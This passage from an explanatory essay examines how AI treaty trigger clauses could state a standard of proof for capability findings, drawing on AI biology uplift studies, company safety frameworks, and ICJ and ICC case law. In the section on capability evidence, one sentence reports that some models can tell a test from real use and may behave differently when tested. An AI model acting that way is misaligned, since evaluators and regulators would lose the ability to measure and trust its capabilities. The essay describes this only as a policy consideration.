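# Writing an explicit standard of proof into AI treaty trigger clauses

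## What a trigger clause has to settle

A treaty's trigger clause names the finding that sets off a duty, such as stopping an activity, admitting inspectors or filing a report. Several proposals for an international agreement on artificial intelligence contain one, and the usual duty is to pause the training of a model. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed these proposals and found that most set the trigger at an amount of compute, the quantity of calculation that goes into training. Inspectors can count compute, but it is an imperfect proxy for danger. The alternative is a capability trigger, which depends on what the model can do. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) uses compute but states a preference for limiting training by capability.

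No treaty with a capability trigger appears to be in force. Under such a treaty, a court or expert body would have to decide, from imperfect tests, whether a particular model had crossed the capability threshold. The standard of proof is how sure it must be to find that the model has. Drafters can write that standard into the treaty or leave it to the court or expert body.

A treaty might say, "Training shall stop if a model can give serious help with a mass-casualty weapon." Companies already use similar wording. Anthropic's 2026 system card for the model Claude Mythos 5.1 (a safety report that accompanies a release) has a threshold for models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons. The company concedes that it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes it.

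Experiments in biology show why. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave novices hard problems to solve at a computer, some with AI models and some with only the internet. The novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) put 153 novices in a real laboratory for eight weeks, with tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI models finished the core tasks, against five of the 76 with only the internet. The AI group did get further through the intermediate steps, and so few people finished in either group that the trial had little power to detect a difference.

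In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined the participants' notebooks and chat transcripts in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* For one task, molecular cloning, the original coding implied that 56 people in the AI group had asked for the right DNA fragments. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had gone on to use fragments and a method that could have worked, and 12 people succeeded. Much of the failure therefore happened at the computer, where the mid-2025 models gave kinds of bad advice that 2026 models no longer give. A government that wants a halt can accurately cite the computer study and the reanalysis, and one that opposes a halt can just as accurately cite the laboratory trial.

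### The six parts of the clause

The example sentence loosely names a capability and a consequence. A complete clause would also specify what evidence counts, the standard of proof, who bears the burden of proof, and the finding body, which decides whether the model has crossed the threshold.

"Serious help" could describe what a model does or the damage that follows. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) found this difference in company rules on cyberattacks in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. One of OpenAI's thresholds depends on what the model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on the additional harm expected, so the same model can cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's. They propose translating both into expected harm, calculated as the number of attempts a year times the chance that an attempt succeeds times the harm per success. For biological weapons, they judged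 the evidence too thin to support any number. Company wording also offers little to copy, since *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that Anthropic quantitatively defines only one of its capability thresholds, the one for the speed of AI research.

Drafters also have to settle what counts as evidence. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives that 2026 model the highest scores its testers had recorded on three of four biology knowledge benchmarks. Drafters have to decide whether such scores can substitute for a laboratory trial, and whether a trial of last year's models is evidence about this year's. If they rely on benchmarks, they also have to specify which scores trigger which response. xAI named its benchmarks but did not settle this, according to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025).

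Capability evidence is unusual because a test only samples a model's behaviour under particular prompts, tools and time limits. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, cites the finding that models which fail a bare test often succeed with better tools and set-up. A weak result may therefore reflect weak testing. It may also reflect a model that behaves differently under test, since AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) reports that some models can now tell a test from real use.

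That makes the burden of proof more important than usual, because it decides who loses when the evidence falls short. Scholefield and colleagues describe a disagreement about this burden. Luca Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to prove a model dangerous, and wants tests convincing enough to do so, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could create bioweapons. (He later co-authored the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues.) Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who have drafted treaty proposals, would make developers supply affirmative evidence of safety, as other high-risk industries do. Under this inverted standard, the halt applies unless someone shows that the model is safe. Nobody can show this at present, so a literal inverted standard adopted today would work as a ban. The UK's AI Security Institute has stated that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe, and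 Miotti and Wasil accept that the ideal proof is out of reach and suggest broader risk assessments instead.

Inverting the burden of proof also leaves open how certain the finding body must be. Anthropic switched on stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because it could "no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with basic scientific training to develop weapons. The word "confidently" sets a standard of proof without specifying how much certainty is required. A finding body that had to be only 60% sure a model was safe would clear some models that it would stop if it had to be 99% sure.

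A trigger clause also has to settle who sits on the body that makes the finding. Scholefield and colleagues would give the power to pause development to an international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of the company's own leaders makes recommendations on safeguards. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers an expert council for deciding when to relax a limit. The question put to that council matters as much as its membership. If governments ask for the overall likelihood of catastrophe, the experts must weigh unemployment against extinction, and a government that weighs them differently may not sign. Asking about a list of specific technical problems leaves less to dispute, but Finke warns that a condition that is easy to verify tends to be a less accurate guide to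 the risk.

The consequence affects all of this, because people will accept weaker evidence for a mild measure than for a severe one. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* recommends a lower threshold for reporting a capability than for treating the risk as unacceptable. Ending a halt also requires a finding that training can resume, and drafters have little precedent for it because the arms-control and environmental treaties in Finke's survey contain no specific criteria for ending the whole agreement. That finding could have its own standard and burden of proof.

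### The standards, from lowest to highest

Lawyers use standard phrases for degrees of certainty. The table lists the common ones and what each might mean for the example sentence.

| Standard | What the finding body must conclude | With mixed results on weapons help |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable grounds | The evidence would lead a reasonable person to suspect or believe the fact, though other explanations remain open | One credible test that shows serious help may be enough |
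| Balance of probabilities (in US courts, preponderance of the evidence) | The fact is more likely than not | The evidence for serious help must outweigh the evidence against it, by any margin |
| Clear and convincing evidence | A firm belief that the fact is true | The contrary results need a good explanation, such as an outdated model |
| Proof beyond reasonable doubt | No reasonable doubt remains | One sound contrary trial, left unexplained, would probably defeat the finding |

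The International Court of Justice has a further phrase, "fully conclusive evidence", for its highest standard, which it applies to charges such as genocide.

The choice of standard can matter a great deal, as *Addington v Texas* (1979) shows. A mother in Texas petitioned to have her son committed to a mental hospital indefinitely. He argued for proof beyond reasonable doubt, but the Texas Supreme Court held that a preponderance was enough, according to Justia's case summary. The US Supreme Court chose the intermediate standard, clear and convincing evidence, as a fair balance between the individual's rights and the state's concerns. The Texas court defined that standard as proof that produces "a firm belief or conviction", without giving a percentage; Go Syfert's *State v. Addington, 588 S.W.2d 569 (Tex. 1979)* reproduces the definition. Courts rarely attach numbers to these phrases, apart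 from the balance of probabilities, which by definition means more than half.

Some arithmetic explains why more than one standard exists. Let *p* be the probability that the model has the dangerous capability, *H* the cost of halting a harmless model, and *M* the cost of missing a dangerous one. A halt has the lower expected cost when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *H*, which rearranges to

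*p* > *H* / (*H* + *M*).

If a missed halt and a needless halt are equally harmful, the threshold probability is 50%, the balance of probabilities. If a missed halt is nine times as harmful, the threshold drops to 10%, which is closer to suspicion than to proof. If a needless halt is nine times as harmful, the threshold rises to 90%.

Gravity can therefore raise or lower the standard of proof. Courts that practise gravity scaling, such as the International Court of Justice, require more certainty for more serious charges because a wrong finding does more damage to the accused. Under the formula, a more serious danger raises *M* and lowers the standard. A weapons-capability finding involves both a serious charge and a serious danger, so without a written standard, the body making the finding would have to decide which consideration governs.

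### How dangerous, how sure, how many

The capability threshold sets how dangerous a model must be to trigger the clause. The standard of proof sets how sure the body making the finding must be that the model has reached that threshold. The voting rule sets how many members of that body must agree. Negotiators can make the treaty stricter or looser by changing any of the three, and it is easy to mistake a change in one for a change in another.

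The trial by Hong and colleagues illustrates how a finding can depend on both the definition of "serious help" and the standard of proof. Pooling results across tasks, they estimated that AI help multiplied a novice's chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4 (95% range 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability of any improvement. That would easily satisfy the balance of probabilities if "serious help" meant any improvement. It would not if "serious help" meant doubling the chance of success, because the probability of a doubling is only about one in seven, by a rough calculation from the published range. If drafters kept the doubling requirement but lowered the standard to reasonable grounds, the evidence might be enough, since a one-in-seven chance of something this dangerous could well justify suspicion.

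In practice, OpenAI has separated the capability threshold from the certainty that a model has reached it. When it released ChatGPT agent in 2025, it stated that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm, its defined threshold, but took precautions anyway. Its two cyber announcements in 2026 applied the same capability threshold with different degrees of certainty. OpenAI first announced that it could not rule out capabilities at its Critical level, the higher of its two thresholds. In September, its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra stated that this model meets the Critical threshold.

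The voting rule is separate from the standard of proof. Anthropic reports that three chemistry experts rated the help Claude Mythos 5.1 could give on a scale from 0 to 4. Two found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it a 0. The experts had no treaty to apply, but a panel split like that would make the finding under a majority rule but not under a unanimity rule, whatever the standard of proof.

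A lopsided vote is not strong proof either. If five panel members each think it 55% likely that a model has crossed the line, all five would find against it on the balance of probabilities, but none would under a clear-and-convincing standard. If three members instead think it 90% likely and two think it 40% likely, the panel would make the finding under either standard if a majority is enough, but under neither if the vote must be unanimous. A state that fears a hasty halt could ask for a higher standard, which protects it against thin evidence, or for a larger majority, which protects it against a faction on the panel.

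### When suspicion is the trigger

Drafters can also put a standard of proof in the trigger itself. The sentence could become "Training shall stop if the inspectorate has reasonable grounds to suspect that a model can give serious help with a mass-casualty weapon." The inspectors would then need only reasonable grounds for suspicion and would no longer have to establish that the model can help.

The developer's government then argues before a tribunal that the inspectors had no such grounds. The tribunal has to decide whether reasonable grounds existed on the day of the order, not what the model can do. The words "reasonable grounds to suspect" do not specify how certain the tribunal must be that those grounds existed. Suppose the inspectors relied on a leaked test log in which the model talks a novice through a production step, and the government calls the log a forgery. Both sides may agree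 that a genuine log would justify suspicion, but whether it is genuine is an ordinary question of fact. One tribunal might settle it on the balance of probabilities. Another might require near-certainty because a halt is so serious, which would remove much of the latitude the low trigger gave the inspectors. A third might ask only whether the inspectors were reasonable to believe the log.

A treaty meant to let suspicion justify a halt can set a standard of proof in two places, one for the inspectors and one for the tribunal that reviews them. It also needs a rule on later evidence. If a better test clears the model six months later, the case for lifting the halt is strong, but the original order may still have been lawful because there were real grounds for it at the time.

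### The choice

Drafters can fix the standard of proof in the treaty text or leave the finding body to set it case by case. A clause that fixes the standard might read, "Training shall stop if the panel finds it more likely than not that a model can give serious help with a mass-casualty weapon." A clause that leaves it open might read, "Training shall stop if the panel determines that a model can give such help." Under the second wording, the panel still applies a standard every time it decides, but its members choose that standard themselves. They may choose a different one for the next model, and the governments concerned may learn which standard was used only when they read the decision.

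## The International Court of Justice, with and without a threshold in the treaty

The International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states, has applied both kinds of treaty. The Genocide Convention of 1948 defines genocide as killing or certain other acts committed with intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part. It contains no standard of proof, so the Court chooses one. The International Convention for the Suppression of the Financing of Terrorism of 1999 gives the Court slightly more guidance. Its articles impose different duties in different words, and in 2024 the Court applied different evidence thresholds to them.

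### The Genocide Convention: no standard in the text

Under the Genocide Convention, the Court practises gravity scaling, which means it requires stronger evidence for graver charges. In *Corfu Channel* (1949), a case about mines that struck British warships in Albanian waters, it refused to find that Albania had colluded in laying them because the evidence was not certain enough for so grave a charge. In *Bosnia v. Serbia* (2007), it turned this into a general rule that charges of exceptional gravity, such as genocide, require "fully conclusive" evidence.

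On that standard, the Court held Serbia responsible for failing to prevent and punish genocide, but not for committing it. *From Fact Finding to Fact Proving at the ICJ* (Opinio Juris, May 2026) argues that the Court's approach to evidence makes findings of genocide "institutionally rare".

Six months later, on 19 November, the Court found by nine votes to six in *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, during military "clearance operations" in 2017. The international lawyer Marko Milanovic pointed out the same day, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), that this was the first such finding against any state. According to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, an unofficial guide to the judgment, the Court accepted an estimate of at least 10,000 dead and found that more than 700,000 people had fled to Bangladesh.

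The judges addressed the standard of proof only in paragraph 80 of 646. They reaffirmed that proving genocide requires fully conclusive evidence and that the necessary certainty depends on the seriousness of the allegation. The Court declined Judge Charlesworth's invitation to take a different approach, as Milanovic explains in *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). He considers the standard indistinguishable in practice from proof beyond reasonable doubt, which is also how Myanmar's counsel described it at the January hearings.

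Milanovic also disagrees with Charlesworth about which accusations the standard covers. He thinks it would apply equally to crimes against humanity and war crimes, not only to genocide. A court applying an AI treaty that specifies no standard of proof could set this one aside if it were limited to genocide. But if the standard follows from the gravity of an accusation in general, any government facing a grave enough accusation could demand it.

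The Court gave far more space, 49 paragraphs, to how much weight different kinds of evidence deserved, including what to make of Myanmar's failure to cooperate. Much of the evidence came from United Nations investigators. One team had worked to a standard of "reasonable grounds to believe", well below the Court's own. According to Milanovic, the judges treated its findings with some caution but considered its methods rigorous. A second team had collected evidence with proof beyond reasonable doubt in mind, and the Court gave its reports considerable weight. A court that applies a high standard can therefore rely partly on findings made to a lower one if it trusts the methods. An AI inspectorate that reported only on reasonable grounds could still be useful to a tribunal that needed near-certainty.

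The high standard excluded one of the four kinds of genocidal act that The Gambia alleged. The Court held that The Gambia had not conclusively proved the imposition of measures to prevent births within the group.

### The "only reasonable inference"

Intent was harder to prove than the acts. The legal commentator David Allen Green observes in *Genocide, in all the circumstances* (2026) that a genocidal government is unlikely to declare its purpose. The Court therefore had to infer intent from conduct, which its case law allows only if intent to destroy the group is the only reasonable inference.

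The judges first assembled the circumstances, including discriminatory laws, hate speech, earlier military operations, the selective targeting of Rohingya villages, sexual violence and attacks on children. They then asked whether anything else could explain the pattern. Myanmar said it was countering terrorism after an armed Rohingya group attacked police and army posts. The Court accepted that those attacks had happened but found many features of the operations inconsistent with counter-insurgency. Green picks out two: soldiers systematically shot at people who were running away, and the authorities replaced Rohingya villages with permanent structures such as security bases.

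Expulsion was a more difficult rival explanation, because an army that wants to drive people out may also kill and burn. Klamberg (2026) explains in *The Only Reasonable Inference* that genocidal intent must be the only reasonable inference, but need not be the army's only intent. An army can mean to expel part of a population and to destroy it as well, so evidence of a plan to expel does not defeat the charge. The charge fails if expulsion, without any intent to destroy, is a reasonable explanation of all the evidence. The judges agreed on this test but disagreed about which inferences the evidence allowed.

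Six of them dissented jointly: Vice-President Sebutinde, Judges Tomka, Abraham, Xue and Nolte, and Judge ad hoc Kress. (A judge ad hoc is one whom a party appoints for a single case.) According to the guide to the ruling, they had no doubt that Myanmar's forces had committed serious human rights violations, but they thought that forced displacement and collective punishment were each a reasonable explanation. They also accused the majority of keeping the Court's test in name while loosening it in practice. In Milanovic's summary of their position, the investigators' evidence would not support the inference of intent even if all of it were fully proven. The dispute was therefore about whether intent could be inferred from the facts, and a more precise standard of proof for the facts would not have resolved it.

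Milanovic thinks the accusation is partly accurate as a description. In his fuller assessment for EJIL: Talk!, he concludes that the Court kept both the high standard and the strict test but assessed the evidence much more flexibly than before. He still regards the majority's approach as legitimate on the whole. A change in sources partly explains the difference. In the Bosnian and Croatian cases, the Court could work from the judgments of the criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia and had an obvious incentive to stay consistent with them. In Myanmar's case, it relied mainly on investigators' reports. Milanovic leaves open whether Bosnia or Croatia would have won under the 2026 approach, and he notes that the judges who sat in those earlier cases are among the dissenters.

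Cohen and Shany (2026) are more critical in *Gambia v. Myanmar*, arguing that the new approach makes genocide hard to distinguish from ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity, and that this blurring will not necessarily strengthen the convention's protections. Myanmar's government rejected the ruling as unfair and pointed to the nine-to-six vote (Deccan Chronicle, *Myanmar Rejects ICJ Genocide Ruling As 'Unfair'*, 2026). The split vote shows that judges can agree on both the standard and the inference test and still reach opposite results, so it does not mean that the standard fell.

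### The terrorism financing convention: a threshold for each duty

In *Ukraine v. Russian Federation*, decided on 31 January 2024, Ukraine complained that Russia had failed to act against people raising money for armed groups in eastern Ukraine. The convention makes it an offence to provide or collect funds while intending or knowing that they will pay for terrorist acts, and Ukraine relied only on knowledge.

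Ukraine asked the Court to apply a standard of proof of "convincing" evidence. Russia wanted the standard used for genocide, fully conclusive evidence, under which terrorism financing would have to be the only reasonable inference. The Court sided with Ukraine. It held that the claims were serious but less grave than a charge of genocide, because they concerned duties to take specific measures and to cooperate against terrorism financing.

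Ukraine's case included the shooting down of Flight MH17, a passenger aircraft, and the shelling of civilian areas. The Court did not have to decide whether these were terrorist acts. They did not raise the standard of proof, because the Court based it on the gravity of Russia's alleged failure to act.

The Court then asked, for each article, how much evidence of terrorism financing a state must have before the duty arises. If the duty had arisen, the Court went on to ask whether Russia had breached it.

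| Article and duty | Evidence that triggers the duty | Source of the threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8: freeze funds | Reasonable grounds to suspect that the funds are for terrorism financing | Inferred from the duty, with support from international practice and Russian law | No violation established |
| 9: investigate | Credible information that an "alleged" offender may be in the country | Mostly the text; the Court added that unsubstantiated allegations are not enough | Violation |
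| 10: submit a case for prosecution | At least reasonable grounds to suspect an offence | Inferred from the seriousness of the step | No violation established |
| 12: assist another state's criminal investigation | A request with some detail about the terrorist acts and a sign that the funders knew of them | Inferred from the definition of the offence | No violation established |
| 18: take all practicable measures to cooperate in prevention | No proof that an offence occurred; reasonable suspicion before a state must restrict funding | The text for the first; Article 8 for the second | No violation established |

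None of the five articles explicitly states a standard of proof. Article 9 comes closest, with the word "alleged". Article 8 refers to funds "used or allocated" for the offence, and Russia argued from this wording that the duty to freeze them arose only once someone had established that an offence had taken place.

The Court rejected that reading. It reasoned that freezing is a preventive measure, so it cannot depend on proof of the offence, but that it is also a serious step for the owner of the money, so there must be some real basis for suspicion. The Court found support for this middle position in the recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that works against money laundering and terrorism financing, and in Russian law, which allows a freeze on "sufficient grounds to suspect". It added that identifying suspicious funds requires less evidence than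 freezing them, and that seizing them may call for a different threshold because the consequences are greater.

Article 10 is a better test of how much the text matters. The Court required at least reasonable grounds to suspect an offence, a higher threshold than under Article 9, even though both articles refer to an "alleged offender" and the Article 10 duty applies "without exception whatsoever". It did so because the decision to send a case to prosecutors is serious and ordinarily follows an investigation.

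### Why only the Article 9 claim succeeded

Ukraine's best evidence was two diplomatic notes from August 2014. They named several suspects, gave details of bank accounts and the items bought with the money, and summarised what the armed groups had allegedly done. The Court held that the notes were enough to require an investigation. An investigation is meant to uncover facts, so the information that prompts it can be general and can come from any credible source.

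The same notes did not justify a freeze. The Court held that their descriptions of the alleged terrorist acts were too vague to show that the funders knew what their money would pay for, so Russia had no reasonable grounds for suspicion. For the same reason, the Court rejected the claim under Article 10 and Ukraine's complaint under Article 18 that Russia had not restricted the groups' funding.

Russia lost on Article 9 because of how it responded. In October 2014 it asked Ukraine for "factual data" without specifying what was missing. In July 2015 it reported that it had cleared two suspects and that several others did not exist in Russia or could not be found. After almost a year it had apparently failed even to identify several of the people named. The Court declared a violation and held that Russia must still investigate substantiated allegations, but it granted none of the other remedies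 Ukraine wanted, including compensation.

The thresholds explain only part of the outcome. The Court had too little evidence to treat the armed groups as notorious for terrorism, so it would not infer a funder's knowledge from the recipient's identity. It also read "funds" to exclude weapons, which removed much of Ukraine's case whatever the threshold. A capability trigger could fail in the same way if the treaty defined "serious help" so narrowly that it excluded the strongest test results.

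The case also shows how two standards can apply when suspicion is the trigger. The Court found that, "in the absence of convincing evidence to the contrary", Russia had no reasonable grounds to suspect terrorism financing. Ukraine therefore had to produce convincing evidence that Russia had such grounds.

The judges disagreed most clearly about proof when they applied Article 12, which obliges states to give one another "the greatest measure of assistance" in criminal investigations. Three of the 12 Ukrainian requests before the Court concerned money for people or organisations accused of terrorist acts. Two were about members of the Russian parliament who had posted public fundraising announcements online, and the third about the chief of Russia's general staff. The Court held that none of the three created a duty to help, because none described the terrorist acts in any detail or indicated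 that the funders knew about them.

*Dissenting Opinion of Judge Sebutinde* (2024) called this threshold "unnecessarily stringent" and an impracticable burden on states that need help. Sebutinde would have found violations of Articles 12 and 18. *Separate Opinion of President Donoghue* (2024) also concluded that Russia had violated Article 12. In *Separate Opinion, Partly Concurring and Partly Dissenting, of Judge ad hoc Tuzmukhamedov* (2024), the judge whom Russia had appointed thought the Article 9 threshold was too low and found no violations.

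Sebutinde's objection is persuasive. A state asks for assistance because the evidence is in another country, and it may be unable to establish from outside what a funder knew. The Court accepted that reasoning for investigations under Article 9 but not for requests under Article 12. An AI treaty could create the same problem if inspectors had to describe a model's dangerous behaviour in detail before they could access it.

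### Gravity of what?

An AI treaty might require training to stop if a panel "determines" that a model can give serious help with a mass-casualty weapon, without stating a standard of proof. If the panel made that finding and the government concerned refused to order the halt, another government might sue. The Court ties the standard of proof to the gravity of the allegation, and the two governments would disagree about what is grave.

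The government that refuses would argue that an accusation this grave, of harbouring a model that could help to kill large numbers of people, needs fully conclusive evidence. Few capability findings could meet that standard. The Court has never given a figure for "fully conclusive", but suppose it means 95% certainty. If the aim is to minimise expected harm, that threshold makes sense only if a needless halt does at least 19 times as much harm as a missed one.

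The "only reasonable inference" test would make matters worse. If novices do well with a model on computer-based biology problems, one reasonable inference is that the model could help them build a weapon. Another, which has some support from the 2026 trial with 153 novices, is that the skill does not carry over to a laboratory. The Court devised the test to establish a state's intent in a final judgment, not to assess a technical capability as a precaution. Judges have applied it too broadly before. A chamber of the International Criminal Court did so when deciding on the arrest warrant for Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, and the appeals judges corrected it.

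The government that wants the halt would point to the gravity of the danger, which lowers the standard by the same arithmetic. If "reasonable grounds" means about 20% certainty, that threshold is right when a missed halt does four times as much harm as a needless one. Many people would put the ratio much higher for a mass-casualty weapon.

The Court's record gives this argument some support. In 2020 the judges ordered Myanmar to take emergency steps to prevent genocidal acts and preserve evidence, as Courthouse News recalls, more than six years before they were fully convinced that genocide had taken place. The threshold for freezing funds similarly allows a freeze before anyone has proved an offence.

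In both precedents, the Court allowed early action because the measure was preventive, but it did not lower the threshold further to account for the severity of the harm. When the Court decides whether a state has committed genocide, a graver harm also means a graver accusation, and the Court has always required stronger proof for graver accusations.

A capability finding can have serious consequences without accusing anyone. The developer may have discovered the capability itself and reported it promptly, and its government may have complied with every duty in the treaty. The finding then resembles an engineer's conclusion that a dam is unsafe, which is costly for the owner and alarming for the people downstream but alleges no wrongdoing. Without an accusation, the main reason for a heightened standard of proof no longer applies.

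Only at the next stage might someone accuse the government of wrongdoing, by alleging that it let training continue after the finding or hid the test results. Even then, the terrorism financing case is the closer precedent, because the charge would be that a state failed to carry out a preventive duty. The Court required convincing evidence for that, not fully conclusive evidence. A charge that the government had deliberately developed the model as a weapon would be graver, and the Court might then apply the higher standard.

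The severity of the measure also affects how much evidence is needed. Applied to AI, the terrorism financing judgment suggests that a duty to test a model would need the least evidence, a temporary pause would need reasonable grounds for suspicion, and permanent deletion of the model would need more. A government could object that a training halt is far more serious than a frozen bank account, because the country may lose its position in a strategic industry. That is a fair reason to require more evidence for a long halt, but a weaker one for a short pause that ends unless the panel renews it.

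If the treaty sets no standard of proof, a court could require fully conclusive evidence throughout, require convincing evidence throughout, or apply different standards to the panel's finding and the government's conduct. Under the third approach, it would ask whether the panel had reasonable grounds for its finding, and require convincing evidence that the government had disobeyed. This approach fits the 2024 judgment best, and it treats whether a model is dangerous as a separate question from whether a state is at fault. The court could also draw on the recommendations of intergovernmental bodies and the respondent's own law, as it did in 2024. A government whose own regulator may suspend a model on suspicion would struggle to argue that an international panel needs near-certainty.

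The judges would not have to choose that approach, however. They might read "determines" to mean that the panel must establish the capability, not merely suspect it. They might also consider the halt so damaging that they treat the finding as effectively an accusation.

The verb a treaty uses for a state's duty could also affect when the state is in breach. In *Bosnia v. Serbia* the Court held that a state breaches its duty to prevent genocide only if genocide takes place. In 2024 it declined to apply that rule to the terrorism financing convention, because Article 18 requires states to "cooperate in the prevention" of the offence, whereas the Genocide Convention requires them to "prevent" genocide. Milanovic identifies the duty to prevent genocide as the one point on which the 2026 judgment clearly departs from earlier case law, so the older rule may no longer be safe to rely on. If a court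 applied that rule to an AI treaty that required states to "prevent" catastrophic misuse, nobody could establish a breach until the catastrophe had happened.

The answer would also come late. Ukraine's case took seven years from application to judgment, and The Gambia's took about as long. During a case of that length, the panel would be making findings about new models without a settled standard of proof. Drafters who want to leave the standard open could still rule out the harshest reading by adding one sentence stating that a finding about a model does not imply a breach by the state where the developer trained it.

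## The Rome Statute's four standards for four stages

The *Rome Statute* (1998) created the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals, not states, for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. The treaty's text sets a separate standard of proof for each stage of a case, whereas the terrorism financing convention left the judges to infer most of its thresholds, article by article.

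| Articles | Operative words | Who applies them | What they permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 and 53 | "reasonable basis to proceed" | The Prosecutor, and in some cases pre-trial judges | An investigation |
| 58 | "reasonable grounds to believe" | Pre-trial judges | An arrest warrant |
| 61 | "substantial grounds to believe" | Pre-trial judges | A trial |
| 66 | "beyond reasonable doubt" | Trial judges | A conviction and punishment |

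Article 53 requires the Prosecutor to open an investigation "unless he or she determines that there is no reasonable basis to proceed". Nobody has to name a suspect at this stage. If neither a state nor the UN Security Council has referred the situation to the ICC, Article 15 also requires permission from the judges, who apply the same "reasonable basis to proceed" standard.

An arrest warrant under Article 58 requires reasonable grounds to believe that a particular person committed a crime. Arrest must also appear necessary, for example to ensure that the suspect appears at trial. Under Article 61, the judges hold a hearing to decide whether the evidence for each charge justifies a trial. Only a conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, and Article 66 places the burden of proof on the Prosecutor. If the judges refuse to authorise an investigation or confirm a charge, the Prosecutor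 may try again with new evidence.

The Statute does not define these phrases, but they get stricter as the harm from a mistake grows. A needless investigation wastes money and may damage reputations. A mistaken arrest jails someone temporarily, and a mistaken conviction may imprison them for life.

The Rome Statute raises its standard of proof as the court's next step becomes more severe, even if the accusation stays the same throughout. Article 58 uses the same wording for a suspect accused of genocide as for one accused of pillaging. The International Court of Justice, by contrast, raises its standard with the gravity of the charge.

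### The Bashir warrant

In July 2008 the Prosecutor, Luis Moreno Ocampo, applied for a warrant to arrest Omar al-Bashir, then president of Sudan. He alleged genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes against the Fur, Masalit and Zaghawa groups in Darfur. He relied entirely on inference to show that Bashir intended to destroy these groups.

In March 2009, the International Criminal Court's pre-trial judges issued a warrant for crimes against humanity and war crimes but refused, by two to one, to include genocide (*Decision on the Prosecution's Application for a Warrant of Arrest*, 2009). The majority named the correct standard, reasonable grounds to believe, and then looked for other explanations of the evidence. It reasoned that if the government had concealed crimes, they might have been war crimes. It read the official statements the Prosecutor relied on as suggesting an intent to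 persecute the groups, not to destroy them, and found that conditions in the camps for displaced people differed significantly from his description. The majority rejected the genocide counts because genocidal intent was "only one of several reasonable conclusions".

Judge Anita Ušacka dissented. She thought that genocidal intent was a reasonable conclusion from the same evidence, and that a warrant did not require it to be the only one.

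The majority had conflated two tests. It first asked whether the only reasonable conclusion was that *reasonable grounds* existed for believing in genocidal intent. That test is strict but compatible with a low standard of proof. Someone who smells smoke can be certain there are grounds to suspect a fire without being certain there is a fire. In its next paragraph, the majority required *genocidal intent itself* to be the only reasonable conclusion, which is much harder to show.

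### How the wording decided the appeal

To appeal, Moreno Ocampo needed permission from the chamber that had ruled against him. The chamber allowed him to raise one of his three issues, whether Article 58 required the "only reasonable conclusion" test.

A Sudanese trade union federation and the Sudan International Defence Group argued against him. Article 58 requires the judges to be "satisfied" that reasonable grounds exist, and the two groups read this to mean that the judges must be certain that such grounds exist. They also argued that Ušacka and the majority had agreed on the standard and differed only in how they assessed the evidence.

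The second argument was more dangerous for the Prosecutor. ICC appeals judges usually defer somewhat to a lower chamber's findings of fact but decide questions of law for themselves. He therefore needed to show a legal error, and the Statute's wording allowed him to.

All five appeals judges agreed with the Prosecutor in the International Criminal Court's *Judgment on the appeal of the Prosecutor* (2010). They compared Articles 58, 61 and 66 and found it "evident from the wording" that "substantial grounds to believe" and "beyond reasonable doubt" were higher standards than "reasonable grounds to believe". Judges considering a warrant therefore should not demand the proof that a later stage requires.

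The appeals judges reasoned that if genocidal intent must be the only reasonable conclusion, the Prosecutor has to disprove every other reasonable conclusion, which means removing all reasonable doubt. The majority had named the standard in Article 58 but applied the one in Article 66, which was an error of law. To interpret the lower standard in Article 58, the judges drew on the European Court of Human Rights, which asks whether the facts would satisfy an objective observer that the person "may have committed" the offence.

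The argument would have been much weaker if "reasonable grounds to believe" had been the only standard in the treaty. The phrase is flexible enough that a court could plausibly hold that reasonable grounds for believing something as grave as genocide have to be very strong. That reading is hard to defend when the same treaty has two other phrases for stronger proof. Likewise, it would be harder to read the lowest standard in an AI treaty as requiring stronger proof if the treaty also included higher standards.

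The appeals judges left the pre-trial chamber to decide again under the correct standard. In July 2010, sixteen months after its refusal, the chamber found reasonable grounds and issued a warrant for genocide, as the International Criminal Court's *Pre-Trial Chamber I issues a second warrant of arrest* (2010) records. Opinio Juris' *Pre-Trial Chamber Must Reconsider Genocide Charges Against Bashir* (2010), published on the day of the appeal judgment, called the legal issue "easy" and complained that an 18-page decision had taken nearly eight months.

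The delay mattered less because Bashir was already wanted on the other charges. But an AI developer could finish a training run during a delay that long, so a treaty would need a rule on whether training may continue during an appeal.

### Bemba: agreement on the words, disagreement on the verdict

In the Bashir appeal, the judges corrected a chamber that had applied the wrong standard. The Statute's text is much less helpful to judges when they agree on the standard.

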